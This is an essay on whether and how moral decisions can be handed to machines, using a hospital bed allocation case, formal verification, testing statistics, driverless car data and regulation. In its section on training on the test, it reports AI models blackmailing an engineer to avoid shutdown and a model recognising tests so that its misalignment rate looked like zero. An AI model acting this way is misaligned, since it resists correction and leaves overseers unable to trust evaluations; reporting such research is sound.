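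If most readers are fairly good judges of moral advice, their preference is still some evidence that the advice is good. Moor had roughly this in mind when he proposed that people should assess a robot's justifications. Readers are probably good judges of whether armed robbery is wrong, but they have less authority on the letters Appiah receives, since people presumably wrote to him because the answer was not obvious.

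Patients may prefer a charming doctor to a competent one, but medical researchers can find out which doctor's patients recover. These studies had no comparable check, because the raters only read the advice and nobody followed it. Even if someone had, people would have needed a moral standard to decide whether things had turned out well. If the hospital asked the public to rate the program's explanation for giving the bed to Ben, a well-written explanation might be rated highly even if Ana should have had the bed.

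Language models pose a further problem because their training already favours answers that people approve of. The test uses much the same standard as the training, so it lacks the independence that premise 3 requires. If people tend to approve of confident, balanced prose whatever it recommends, the model will have learned to write that way, and the raters will reward it again.

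## What engineering tests can show once a standard is fixed

Suppose people agreed on a theory of ethics, so the hospital no longer had to rely on raters or a disputed answer key. Its engineers could then try to prove that the bed program always follows the theory, or run the program many times and count its mistakes. Neither method would catch everything that could send the bed to the wrong patient.

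### Proving that a machine follows a ranking

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proved something of this kind about a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. The program normally obeys the rules of the air. It uses ethical rankings only when it runs out of ordinary plans, for instance because the aircraft's brakes have failed. A separate planner then generates emergency plans and labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The designers have already ranked these concerns by how serious a violation would be. The program picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares their other violations in the same way.

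*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same team (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues), works through a case in which the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites. The most serious rank is 5.

| Landing site | Concerns the plan might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
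| Field with power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damaging the aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program rejects the field with people because the worst violation there is a 5. The other two sites each have a worst violation of 4, so the program chooses to land on the road, where the next worst violation is a 2, compared with a 3 at the other site.

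The team used a model checker to show that the program always chooses like this. A model checker is software that explores every state a model of the system can reach and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. In the case they checked, another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any moment, and each evasive plan may succeed or fail. The checker explored 54 states and took less than half a minute per property. It proved that whenever the program chose a plan that violated some concern, every other plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. Test flights could not have proved this, because even after a hundred successes the next flight might have gone differently.

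*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, describes another check, which replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with every possible combination of violations. The result therefore did not depend on which emergencies the designers had thought of, but it did depend on which concerns they listed and in what order. The proof would have worked just as well with a terrible order.

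The earlier paper contains an accidental example. The unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft is the most serious concern, so the program turns left. The printed code, presumably by mistake, reverses the ranks, making damage to the unmanned aircraft the most serious concern and hitting the manned one the least. A program that combined the printed ranks with the stated rule would carry straight on, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the most ethical plan available.

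The hospital could likewise rank promises above gains in survival and prove that its program gives Ana the bed. If it reversed the ranking, it could prove just as validly that the program gives Ben the bed. With an agreed theory, the hospital would know which ranking to use.

### When the ranking is right and the choice is wrong

The 2016 proof shows that the program chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner wrongly labels a road as empty, the program can choose a plan that hits a cyclist there without contradicting the proof. The bed program could keep every promise in the records and still break one that a doctor made but never wrote down.

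A model can also leave out too much of the world. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a robot that was supposed to stop people from walking into danger. Researchers modelled its surroundings as a five-by-five grid and calculated how likely the robot was to rescue someone. The results "differed greatly" from those of experiments, largely because the surroundings in the experiments were so unlike the grid.

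People can also make mistakes when they translate a theory into a form a computer can use. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* gives the example of a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. The principle permits an action with some bad effects if the good outweighs the bad and the bad effects are not the means to the good. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity, and 10 to the residents' safety. They expected that if a fire broke out at night, the house would turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, for a total of 9.

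The system did not evacuate anyone. The residents could not see to leave unless the lights were on. Having the lights on had a negative value, and the principle forbade using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The numbers look harmless, and most people would probably have approved them. The team that built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it would no longer be a means to the evacuation.

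That repair seems sensible, but people can see the need for it only because they already know that a burning house should evacuate its residents. So even with an agreed theory, engineers would want a list of cases with obvious right answers, so they could tell when they had encoded the theory badly.

### What no checker can do for every program

The hospital might buy a program from a company it does not trust and want a computer to check the code. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proved that no computer can do this correctly for every program. In their example, a villain who says she has reformed writes the software for a railway switch and hands over all her code. A robot must release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her if it can. The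 code determines the right choice, but no algorithm can find it in every case.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program called Checker could always do this. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes another program's code and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if it were given its own code as input. Contrary runs for ever if Checker's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker's answer says it will do. This means Checker is wrong about Contrary, so no program can solve the halting problem.

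The villain can hide the same problem in the switch. She takes any program and writes software that, given a signal *n* characters long, runs the program for *n* steps and diverts the train if the program has stopped by then. Her software always responds quickly, but a signal that diverts the train exists only if the program eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise safe switch software could therefore also solve the halting problem.

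*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem, that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is false of many algorithms. A program that adds two numbers and prints the answer will stop, and another program can prove it. The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but one might still work for the hospital's. The hospital can also prevent its program from running forever by setting a time limit and calling a doctor when the time runs out.

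Englert and colleagues accept that the cases a computer cannot decide may be rare and artificial. They recommend that regulators require producers to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine even when finding one is not. A regulator could reject every program that came without a proof. This would exclude some safe programs, but nobody has to cede decisions to them. They also fear that a government could cite their theorem to excuse a crime by an autonomous weapon as an unpreventable malfunction. This would be a poor excuse, because the government could have refused to use a weapon without such a proof.

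### Counting failures that hardly ever happen

Proofs of this kind suit programs whose rules people can read. Sifakis (2023) argues in *Testing System Intelligence* that engineers cannot currently verify neural networks by reasoning about them, so they have to rely on testing. If testing reveals no failures, engineers can put a limit on how common failures are likely to be, but they cannot prove that there are none.

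The limit is easy to calculate. If a program fails with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper bound to be the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the hospital could be 95 percent confident that its program fails less than once in a thousand cases. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million cases without a failure. At ten allocations a day, 3,000 cases take about ten months and three million take more than 800 years.

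*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The report concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

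The requirement can be even stricter. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around one per 100 million hours of operation, and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. Testing one machine to that standard would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years.

These figures are less discouraging for the hospital, because its doctors surely make the wrong choice more often than once in a million cases. If they did so once in a hundred, about 300 cases without a wrong choice by the program would be enough to show that it was no worse. But someone must still be able to recognise a wrong choice. Counting wrongly allocated beds, unlike counting road deaths, would require the agreed theory, or at least agreement about the cases in the hospital's test.

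### Trials from the wrong situations

The bound holds only if the test cases resemble those the program will meet in use. A million miles on dry motorways, for example, provide little evidence of how a car will handle icy streets. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Thomas (2016) replied to someone's estimate, based on the RAND figures, of how many miles a fleet would need, and added the condition that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers.

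Suppose a doctor has promised someone the bed in 10 percent of the hospital's real cases but in 1 percent of its test cases. If the program completes 3,000 test cases without a failure, only 30 of them involved a promise, so it could still be failing in about 10 percent of such cases. That would be about 1 percent of all real cases, ten times the one in a thousand that the hospital thought it had established. If the test included no promises, the program could break every promise even after three million test cases without a failure.

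Simulation makes it easier to run more trials, but it does not solve this problem. Sifakis points out that ten billion simulated miles do not show that a real car is safe unless someone can relate them to real roads, traffic and weather. Repeating nearly the same case does not help either, because only independent trials count in the calculation. And if the company updates the program, the record of trials without failure applies only to the old version.

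Testers of ordinary software save effort by letting one case stand for many similar ones. Sifakis explains that this is risky with neural networks because someone can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice and still cause a network to misclassify it. A correct answer on one picture therefore does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks the same. He sees a further difficulty with language models, because nobody has a good way to measure how fully a set of test questions covers what people might write.

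### Training on the test

Developers can also make a test unrepresentative by training a model on similar cases. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training Claude models not to do this. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* warns that such training makes the test less informative, because the score no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere.

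Training worked better when the examples included reasons. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that examples of good behaviour alone reduced the blackmail rate from 22 percent to 15 percent, while adding ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3 percent. In another set of examples, the model advised people who faced a dilemma instead of facing one itself. Three million tokens of this advice improved the score as much as 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the test, and the improvement carried over better to other situations.

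These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a machine to apply a theory of ethics to unfamiliar patients, since a theory includes reasons as well as verdicts. But Anthropic got them without a tested theory. Some of its training used the company's own statement of how Claude should behave and why, which nobody had validated as an account of what is right.

Other results suggest that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. Two programs trained on the same thousand hospital bed allocations might therefore make different decisions about the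 next patient.

The benefit of such documents is also uncertain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those they described, but that the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. OpenAI calls these results early, and other models or documents might give different ones.

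A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have a misalignment rate of zero on Anthropic's tests, in part because it could recognise when it was being tested. The formula 3/*n* does not correct for this. Every trial comes from situations that the model recognises as tests, so more trials do not show how it behaves in situations that it does not recognise as tests.

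Because behavioural testing has limits, Sifakis concludes that people should also evaluate how a system uses its knowledge to make decisions. In his view, a trustworthy agent must understand the norms that apply to it and act intentionally. The hospital may not need that much, because a program that always chose the right patient would be useful whether or not it understood why. But the hospital can observe only some of the program's choices, and the reasons behind those are often the best guide to the rest. Testers could expect the program to respect other promises if they found that it chose Ana because of the doctor's promise, but not if it chose her because her name came first in the alphabet.

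### What a theory of ethics would cure

An agreed theory would settle how to rank promises against survival, and would show which concerns the designers had left off their list. It could also greatly reduce the work of testing. If an ethicist needs five minutes to judge a case, three million cases would take 125 ethicists a year. With a precise enough theory, a computer could judge them all quickly, as long as someone had recorded the morally relevant facts.

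But if a computer can apply the theory that easily, the hospital has little reason to train a neural network to choose patients. It could write a short program that applies the theory, prove it correct, and use a neural network only to forecast survival and to find promises in the nurses' notes. The remaining mistakes would mostly be factual, such as a poor forecast or an overlooked promise, and a better theory of ethics would not correct them.

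If the theory is instead too subtle for a short program, the hospital could train a model on the theory's verdicts. Even if everyone accepted those verdicts, the hospital would still have to find out whether the model follows the theory with patients unlike those in its training data, and whether it behaves the same way when it cannot detect that it is being tested.

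## How decisions are ceded without an agreed theory of ethics

Hospitals let doctors decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, although no hospital has an agreed theory of ethics. Courts let judges decide who goes to prison, and governments let teenagers drive past schools. None of these people is asked for a tested theory of ethics first. This is the most serious difficulty for premise 4, that the test oracle for moral decisions must be a theory of ethics. If people needed such a theory before trusting anyone with a moral decision, they would never have been justified in trusting doctors, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

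### Doctors, judges and learner drivers

A British driving examiner watches a learner drive for about forty minutes and notes mistakes, but doesn't ask whom the learner would choose to hit in an unavoidable crash. A new doctor works under senior colleagues, who let her do more of the work alone as she improves. A judge usually has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. These arrangements catch a lot of conduct that almost everyone would call bad, and offer some remedy for what they miss. They don't establish whether a doctor is a consequentialist, and a hospital may well employ two doctors who disagree about Ana and Ben.

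A defender of premise 4 could say that doctors have a theory of ethics but can't state it, much as people speak grammatically without being able to write down the grammar. That may be true, but nobody has tested the doctors' unstated theory, so it would not satisfy premise 5. A machine trained on an enormous amount of human writing might also have picked up an unstated theory.

Doctors also tested treatments long before anyone could explain how they worked. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Chemists identified vitamin C almost two centuries later. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used similar examples to argue that doctors can reasonably rely on an AI program they cannot explain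 if they have good evidence that it is accurate. By the same reasoning, a hospital might find out that a program makes good choices before anyone can explain why those choices are good.

The comparison is persuasive as long as people agree on what counts as success. Lind and his sailors knew what recovery looked like. A trial of two bed programs could count survivors, and the program that gives the bed to Ben would do better by that measure. But the trial could not show whether the gain in survival justified breaking the promise to Ana.

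Even doctors have sometimes measured the wrong outcome. In the 1980s they gave many heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a 1989 American trial found that patients on two of the drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Doctors could recognise the mistake because they all agreed that staying alive mattered more than a regular heartbeat. In the case of Ana and Ben, there is no further measure that everyone accepts. The medical comparison therefore refutes premise 4 where people agree on the outcome, but weakens it much less elsewhere.

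### Why a machine might need more checking than a doctor

Charisi and colleagues' point that people share much the same "hardware" gives examiners a reason to treat machines differently. *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a Practical Ethics blog post from the early 2010s, develops the point. Its author deliberately leaves many moral questions to better-informed people and sometimes checks their reasoning. These people may be wrong one time in ten, but there is a limit to how bad a sensible person's mistake will be. A machine could be right 99.99 percent of the time and wildly wrong in the rest. The post's example is two simple pricing programs that drove the price of a book about flies up to $23 million.

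A modern language model would probably notice that the price was absurd, so the example is dated. The limits on human error are also looser than the post suggests. A public inquiry found that the British doctor Harold Shipman had murdered at least 215 of his patients over more than twenty years, and he was licensed for most of that time. Still, people have far more experience of how doctors go wrong than of how a new machine does.

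Using copies of the same program causes a separate problem. Suppose two doctors check the same cases, and each overlooks something important in 5 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it in 5 percent of 5 percent, or one case in 400. If two copies of a program with the same error rate checked the cases instead, the second would repeat the first's mistakes, so the rate would stay at one in 20. A family that moved a patient to another hospital would not get an independent second opinion if both hospitals relied on the same program.

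This overstates the contrast somewhat, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and share some of their mistakes. Mistakes shared by every copy of a program can also be easier to find and correct. If a thousand hospitals each see one patient a year with a rare condition, no single doctor is likely to notice that she handles it badly, but the program's supplier can examine all thousand cases together and correct every copy at once.

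People can also hold a doctor to account, and the prospect of losing her licence presumably makes her more careful. A program has no licence to lose, but the hospital and the supplier can be sued. It is sometimes unclear, though, who should answer for a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

These are good reasons to demand a longer record from a machine than from a doctor, to monitor it more closely, and to have a different system check its choices. They support premise 2, that trust in a new kind of agent must come from validation, but they give little support to premise 4, because none of the extra checks requires a theory of ethics.

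### What the rules require

Lawmakers have also mostly acted without an agreed theory of ethics. For self-driving cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer than they would be without them. The secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the statement takes effect.

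The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that the Law Commissions once offered the public three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. The government chose the competent and careful driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

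The draft lists behaviour that counts as careful and competent driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, because nobody produced a clear definition. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for the same purpose. The government rejected a numerical target, partly because there would be too few vehicles to show whether they had met it. One of the ten draft principles is that the vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This is a moral principle about fairness, and the government adopted it because respondents to an earlier consultation largely supported it.

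The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the consultation closed on 9 September 2026 and the statement should go to Parliament in 2027. A separate permit scheme has allowed trials of driverless taxis since May. But Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that by early September no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage. Uber and the British company Wayve instead launched a taxi service in which software drives while a licensed driver sits ready to intervene and remains legally responsible.

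In 2017 a German government ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a car in an unavoidable accident must put human life before animals and property. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, and nobody may offset one victim against another. But the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also held that a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for any programming of it to be beyond ethical question. In 2021 Germany added the priority of human life and the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics to its road traffic law.

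These rules look like a compromise, since a deontologist will welcome the ban on offsetting victims and a consequentialist will welcome the permission to reduce injuries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons or without settling the reasons. In the hospital case, the ban on choosing by age would not settle whether to keep the promise or choose the larger gain.

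Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them significantly. The exceptions, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, come with safeguards such as the right to contest the decision and have a human review it. When the decision uses health data, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent, which an unconscious patient cannot give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule might therefore still apply to a hospital where a doctor merely signs off on the computer's decision.

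Governments have since begun to loosen this rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which might cover the bed program. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,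 amending the AI Act*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies). The law firm COBALT attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each choice, so a hospital could comply and still cede the decision to a program. It also does not help the overseer know when to step in. A doctor who watches the program give the bed to Ben has to use her own judgment to decide whether that was a mistake.

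Military rules are even vaguer. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, but these must go through rigorous verification and validation, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon thus accepts something close to premise 2 and leaves the moral standard mostly to the laws of war and to whoever decides what is "appropriate".

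The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments meeting in Geneva had agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office. His proposal goes further than the argument for a testable theory, which is only that people may not cede moral decisions yet. Under his proposal, humans would have to keep control even if the theory were produced.

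### A driver judged by its record

Driverless taxis in American cities are the best example so far of ceding decisions to machines on the basis of measured outcomes. Cars run by Waymo, the largest operator, continually decide how much room to give a cyclist or how fast to pass a parked van, without human approval. Staff can respond remotely when a car requests help, but the software does the driving.

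In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police crash records for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

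Waymo conducted that research itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has since published its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies have to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), reports that the rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

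Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. It calculates that human drivers would have been in about 58 such crashes over the same distance.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two reasons for caution about the institute's study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a driver during the study period, and they often travel empty, so there are fewer people aboard to be hurt. Waymo has what seems a good answer to the second. It says that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about 82 percent, almost exactly as much as crashes that injured someone.

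A city that admits these cars on such evidence cedes many life-and-death decisions without a theory of ethics, and this seems justified. The evidence persuades people with different theories because everybody already thinks injuries are bad, and because no group of road users seems to be put at greater risk to protect the others. According to Waymo, injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists.

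The figures could easily have shown fewer injuries overall but more for one group. Suppose a fleet reduced injuries to people in cars from 1,000 a year to 100 but raised injuries to cyclists from 100 to 120. The total would fall from 1,100 to 220, which a consequentialist might welcome. A cyclist could reasonably object, and Britain's draft principle on disproportionate risk might support the objection. Crash records cannot be used to determine whether the cyclist is right. Even Waymo's improvement is uneven across types of crash. Its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent, so they make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

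The data also leave open how safe is safe enough. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the human driver far too low a bar. The head of a road safety association takes nearly the opposite view, complaining in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect the machines to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo says that its published crash figures are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Nobody can yet use those figures to check the British standard directly either, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's.

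Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them alone. Its total is nevertheless close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive if it killed nobody.

The dilemmas that fill the literature on machine ethics hardly affect injury rates, because a car very seldom has to choose which of two people to hit. A fleet could obey the German rule against choosing by age, or break it every time, and have almost the same injury rate. So a record that justifies ceding ordinary driving to machines may contain no evidence about how they would make the rare choices people would most want settled beforehand.

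### Fair terms among people who disagree

People who disagree about outcomes might still agree on a procedure. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that AI designers need to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse as fair, rather than discover the true moral theory. He considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, perhaps human rights. Another is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method, which raises the problem of Arrow's theorem again. The third is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing whom the rules will favour.

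Reasoning from behind the veil clearly favors giving the bed to the patient with more to gain over keeping the promise. Suppose you know that you are either Ana or Ben but not which. Under the first rule, your chance of survival is 40 percent, the average of Ana's 20 percent without the bed and Ben's 60 percent with it. If the promise is kept, your chance is 30 percent, the average of Ana's 50 percent with the bed and Ben's 10 percent without it. A very cautious person who looks only at the worse position would also choose the first rule, because the worse-off patient then has a 20 percent chance instead of 10.

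The answer changes if you care about years of life. Say that Ana, at 25, could expect 55 more years if she survived, and Ben, at 80, could expect 8. Giving Ben the bed then yields an average of 7.9 expected years, and giving it to Ana yields 14.15. So people behind the veil would still have to agree on what to count. A deontologist's more basic objection is that the veil hides what matters. Ana has a claim on the bed because a doctor promised it to her, and someone who doesn't know whether they are Ana can't insist on that promise. They might still choose a rule that protects promises, but only because they want to rely on them.

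Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors expect less agreement than Gabriel does. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, they reject the assumption that rational, well-informed people would all converge on one morality. They think societies hold together because people have conventions, institutions and sanctions for living with disagreement. They therefore argue that AI systems should fit the norms of their setting, let communities adjust them, keep adapting, and answer to several authorities instead of one.

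This approach suits matters that communities can handle separately. For example, one hospital could ban its program from considering age while another allows it. The approach is less helpful inside a single hospital, where patients from different communities need the same bed. Local norms can also be bad, and people who object to them need a basis that is not just another local norm. Leibo and his co-authors would presumably reply that such objections are how norms change, which is true, but norms change slowly this way.

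Agreements also tend to leave out people who face the risk but have no part in the decision. A pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi, unlike its passenger, did not choose to take that risk. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) addresses this by examining the decision to delegate. She imagines a care home where a robot helps residents to stand. A resident called Tom expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter argues that this harm is attributable to the people who delegated the task, including the designers and the care home, even though they were diligent and could not have foreseen it. She argues that they are also to blame if they ignored moral values when assessing the risk, or if the purpose did not justify exposing residents to it.

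On this account, the people who hand over the decision must justify the risk they impose, and they can justify it to Tom without a general theory of ethics. In a 2023 paper, Porter and three co-authors from the University of York proposed that developers should argue explicitly that a system's benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly shared among everyone it affects. To make that argument, the hospital would at least have to write down what Ana loses.

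A decision reached by fair agreement can be legitimate even if it is wrong, as when a jury convicts an innocent person after a fair trial. Similarly, a hospital that adopts a rule after consulting doctors, patients and the public might be justified in letting a program apply it, even if the rule later proves to be wrong. Anyone who objects that validation must show what the program really ought to do would also have to explain why hospitals may make doctors follow rules adopted in the same way.

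### A company's written standard

AI companies have not waited for public agreement on a theory of ethics. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that explains how it wants them to behave and why. The company adopts no theory of ethics in it and uses "good" to mean whatever the word ordinarily means. It treats ethics as an open subject of inquiry, like an unsolved problem in science, and points out that people try to be good without first settling metaethics. Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

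Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its own ethical judgment, because training may have given the model mistaken values that neither the company nor the model has noticed. This is a practical response to the lack of a test oracle, since people who can't confirm that a machine's values are right can still try to remain able to change them.

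*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that constitutions and similar plain-text documents don't distinguish lasting values from slogans, and that vague principles fail in new situations, so companies have to keep patching them. It proposes replacing such text with structured models that record why people value something and how their values support one another, but acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical. Anthropic's document meets part of the criticism because it gives reasons as well as instructions. But reasons can conflict, and a tester could not derive from the document whether Ana or Ben should get the bed.

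A bigger weakness is that the company that wrote the model's standard also earns money from the model, and most of the people affected had no say in it. Gabriel's test requires a document to be acceptable to people who disagree with its authors, and publishing it only lets those people judge whether they can accept it.

### Ceding a little at a time

Anthropic says in the same document that it expects to let its models do more on their own as people gain reason to trust them, and that it wants to avoid granting them high-stakes power that nobody could take back. A hospital could follow the same plan. For the first few months, the program would choose patients without showing its choices to the doctors, who would make the actual decisions, and staff would compare the two. Then it would show its choice to a doctor, who could approve or reject it. Later it might act alone, but only in cases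 where doctors had almost always agreed with it, such as when one patient will certainly die without the bed and the other will recover anyway. Doctors would still decide between Ana and Ben. The hospital would review a random sample of the program's choices and decide in advance how many bad ones would end the arrangement.

Drug companies do roughly this when they test a medicine on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. People need to agree only on the next small group of cases, and they can take the decisions back if they were wrong. Suppose the program makes ten allocations a day, one in a hundred is a serious mistake a doctor would have avoided, and nobody notices for six months. By then it will have made about 1,800 allocations and harmed about 18 patients. If it had made only a tenth of the allocations, it would have harmed about two.

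The stages came too late for those two patients, because the hospital cannot undo a death by reversing its policy. Some decisions could go so badly the first time that there would be no chance to correct the policy, as when an early-warning system mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and launches nuclear missiles. Ceding such decisions in small stages helps little, because success in minor cases is poor evidence about a major one that has never happened.

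Taking a decision back from a machine also becomes harder as people get used to relying on it. In 2025 researchers reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies, which look for growths that may turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of this. But if doctors can lose a skill within months, a hospital that switches off a machine after letting it allocate beds for ten years may have nobody left who is good at the job, and would have to give it to doctors who had never done it.

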